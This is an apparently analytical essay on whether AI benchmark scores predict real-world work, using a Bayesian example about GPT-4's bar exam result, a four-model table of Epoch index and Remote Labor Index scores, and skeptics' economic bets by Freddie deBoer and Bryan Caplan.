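LeCun and Caplan made claims about AI that AI could prove wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor made a claim about a benchmark when they called GPT-4's bar exam result weak evidence that it could practise law. If an AI wins cases in court in 2028, the exam result will still have been weak evidence, because weak evidence sometimes points to the right conclusion.

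Suppose 90% of the models that can do a job would pass a test, but so would 60% of those that can't. A pass is then weak evidence that a model can do the job. Someone who gave the model a 20% chance of being able to do it should raise that to only 27%. Even if the model later turns out to be excellent, 27% was the right estimate on the day of the test.

An objection to a benchmark fails if, across many models, higher scores continue to accompany better work. Four models have both an Epoch index rating and a Remote Labor Index score.

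| Model | Epoch index | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 159 | 6.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 161 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 41.3% |

The releases rank in the same order in both columns, which would happen by chance only one time in 24. But they are successive releases, and any two abilities that improve over time would produce the same pattern, so the match is weaker evidence than it seems. It is still evidence against the claim that benchmark scores carry no information about paid work. It doesn't help predict the size of improvements, since a gain of two points on the index went with a rise of 9.5 percentage points in one case, and a gain of eight points went with a rise of only five in another.

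*zeshen's Shortform* predicts that models will beat benchmarks faster than even the optimists think, while the benchmarks reflect reality less and less. No test score could refute that view, so some skeptics who hold something like it have begun to bet on economic outcomes instead.

The writer Freddie deBoer is betting that the US economy will still look normal on 14 February 2029. He wins only if every condition on a long list holds, including that no occupational category loses half its jobs and that the top 1% receives less than 35% of income. If ten such conditions were independent and each 95% likely, all ten would hold only about 60% of the time. Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, also gives deBoer about a 60% chance of winning, and worries that job losses in some tiny occupation could lose him the bet.

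Caplan has also turned to economic predictions. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, he agrees to pay $5,000 if, in any year up to 2044, world output is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it, and to collect $1,000 otherwise. Quadrupling in 20 years requires average growth of about 7% a year, roughly twice the usual rate. The bet is worth taking for Karnofsky if the chance of a quadrupling or a halving is at least one in six.
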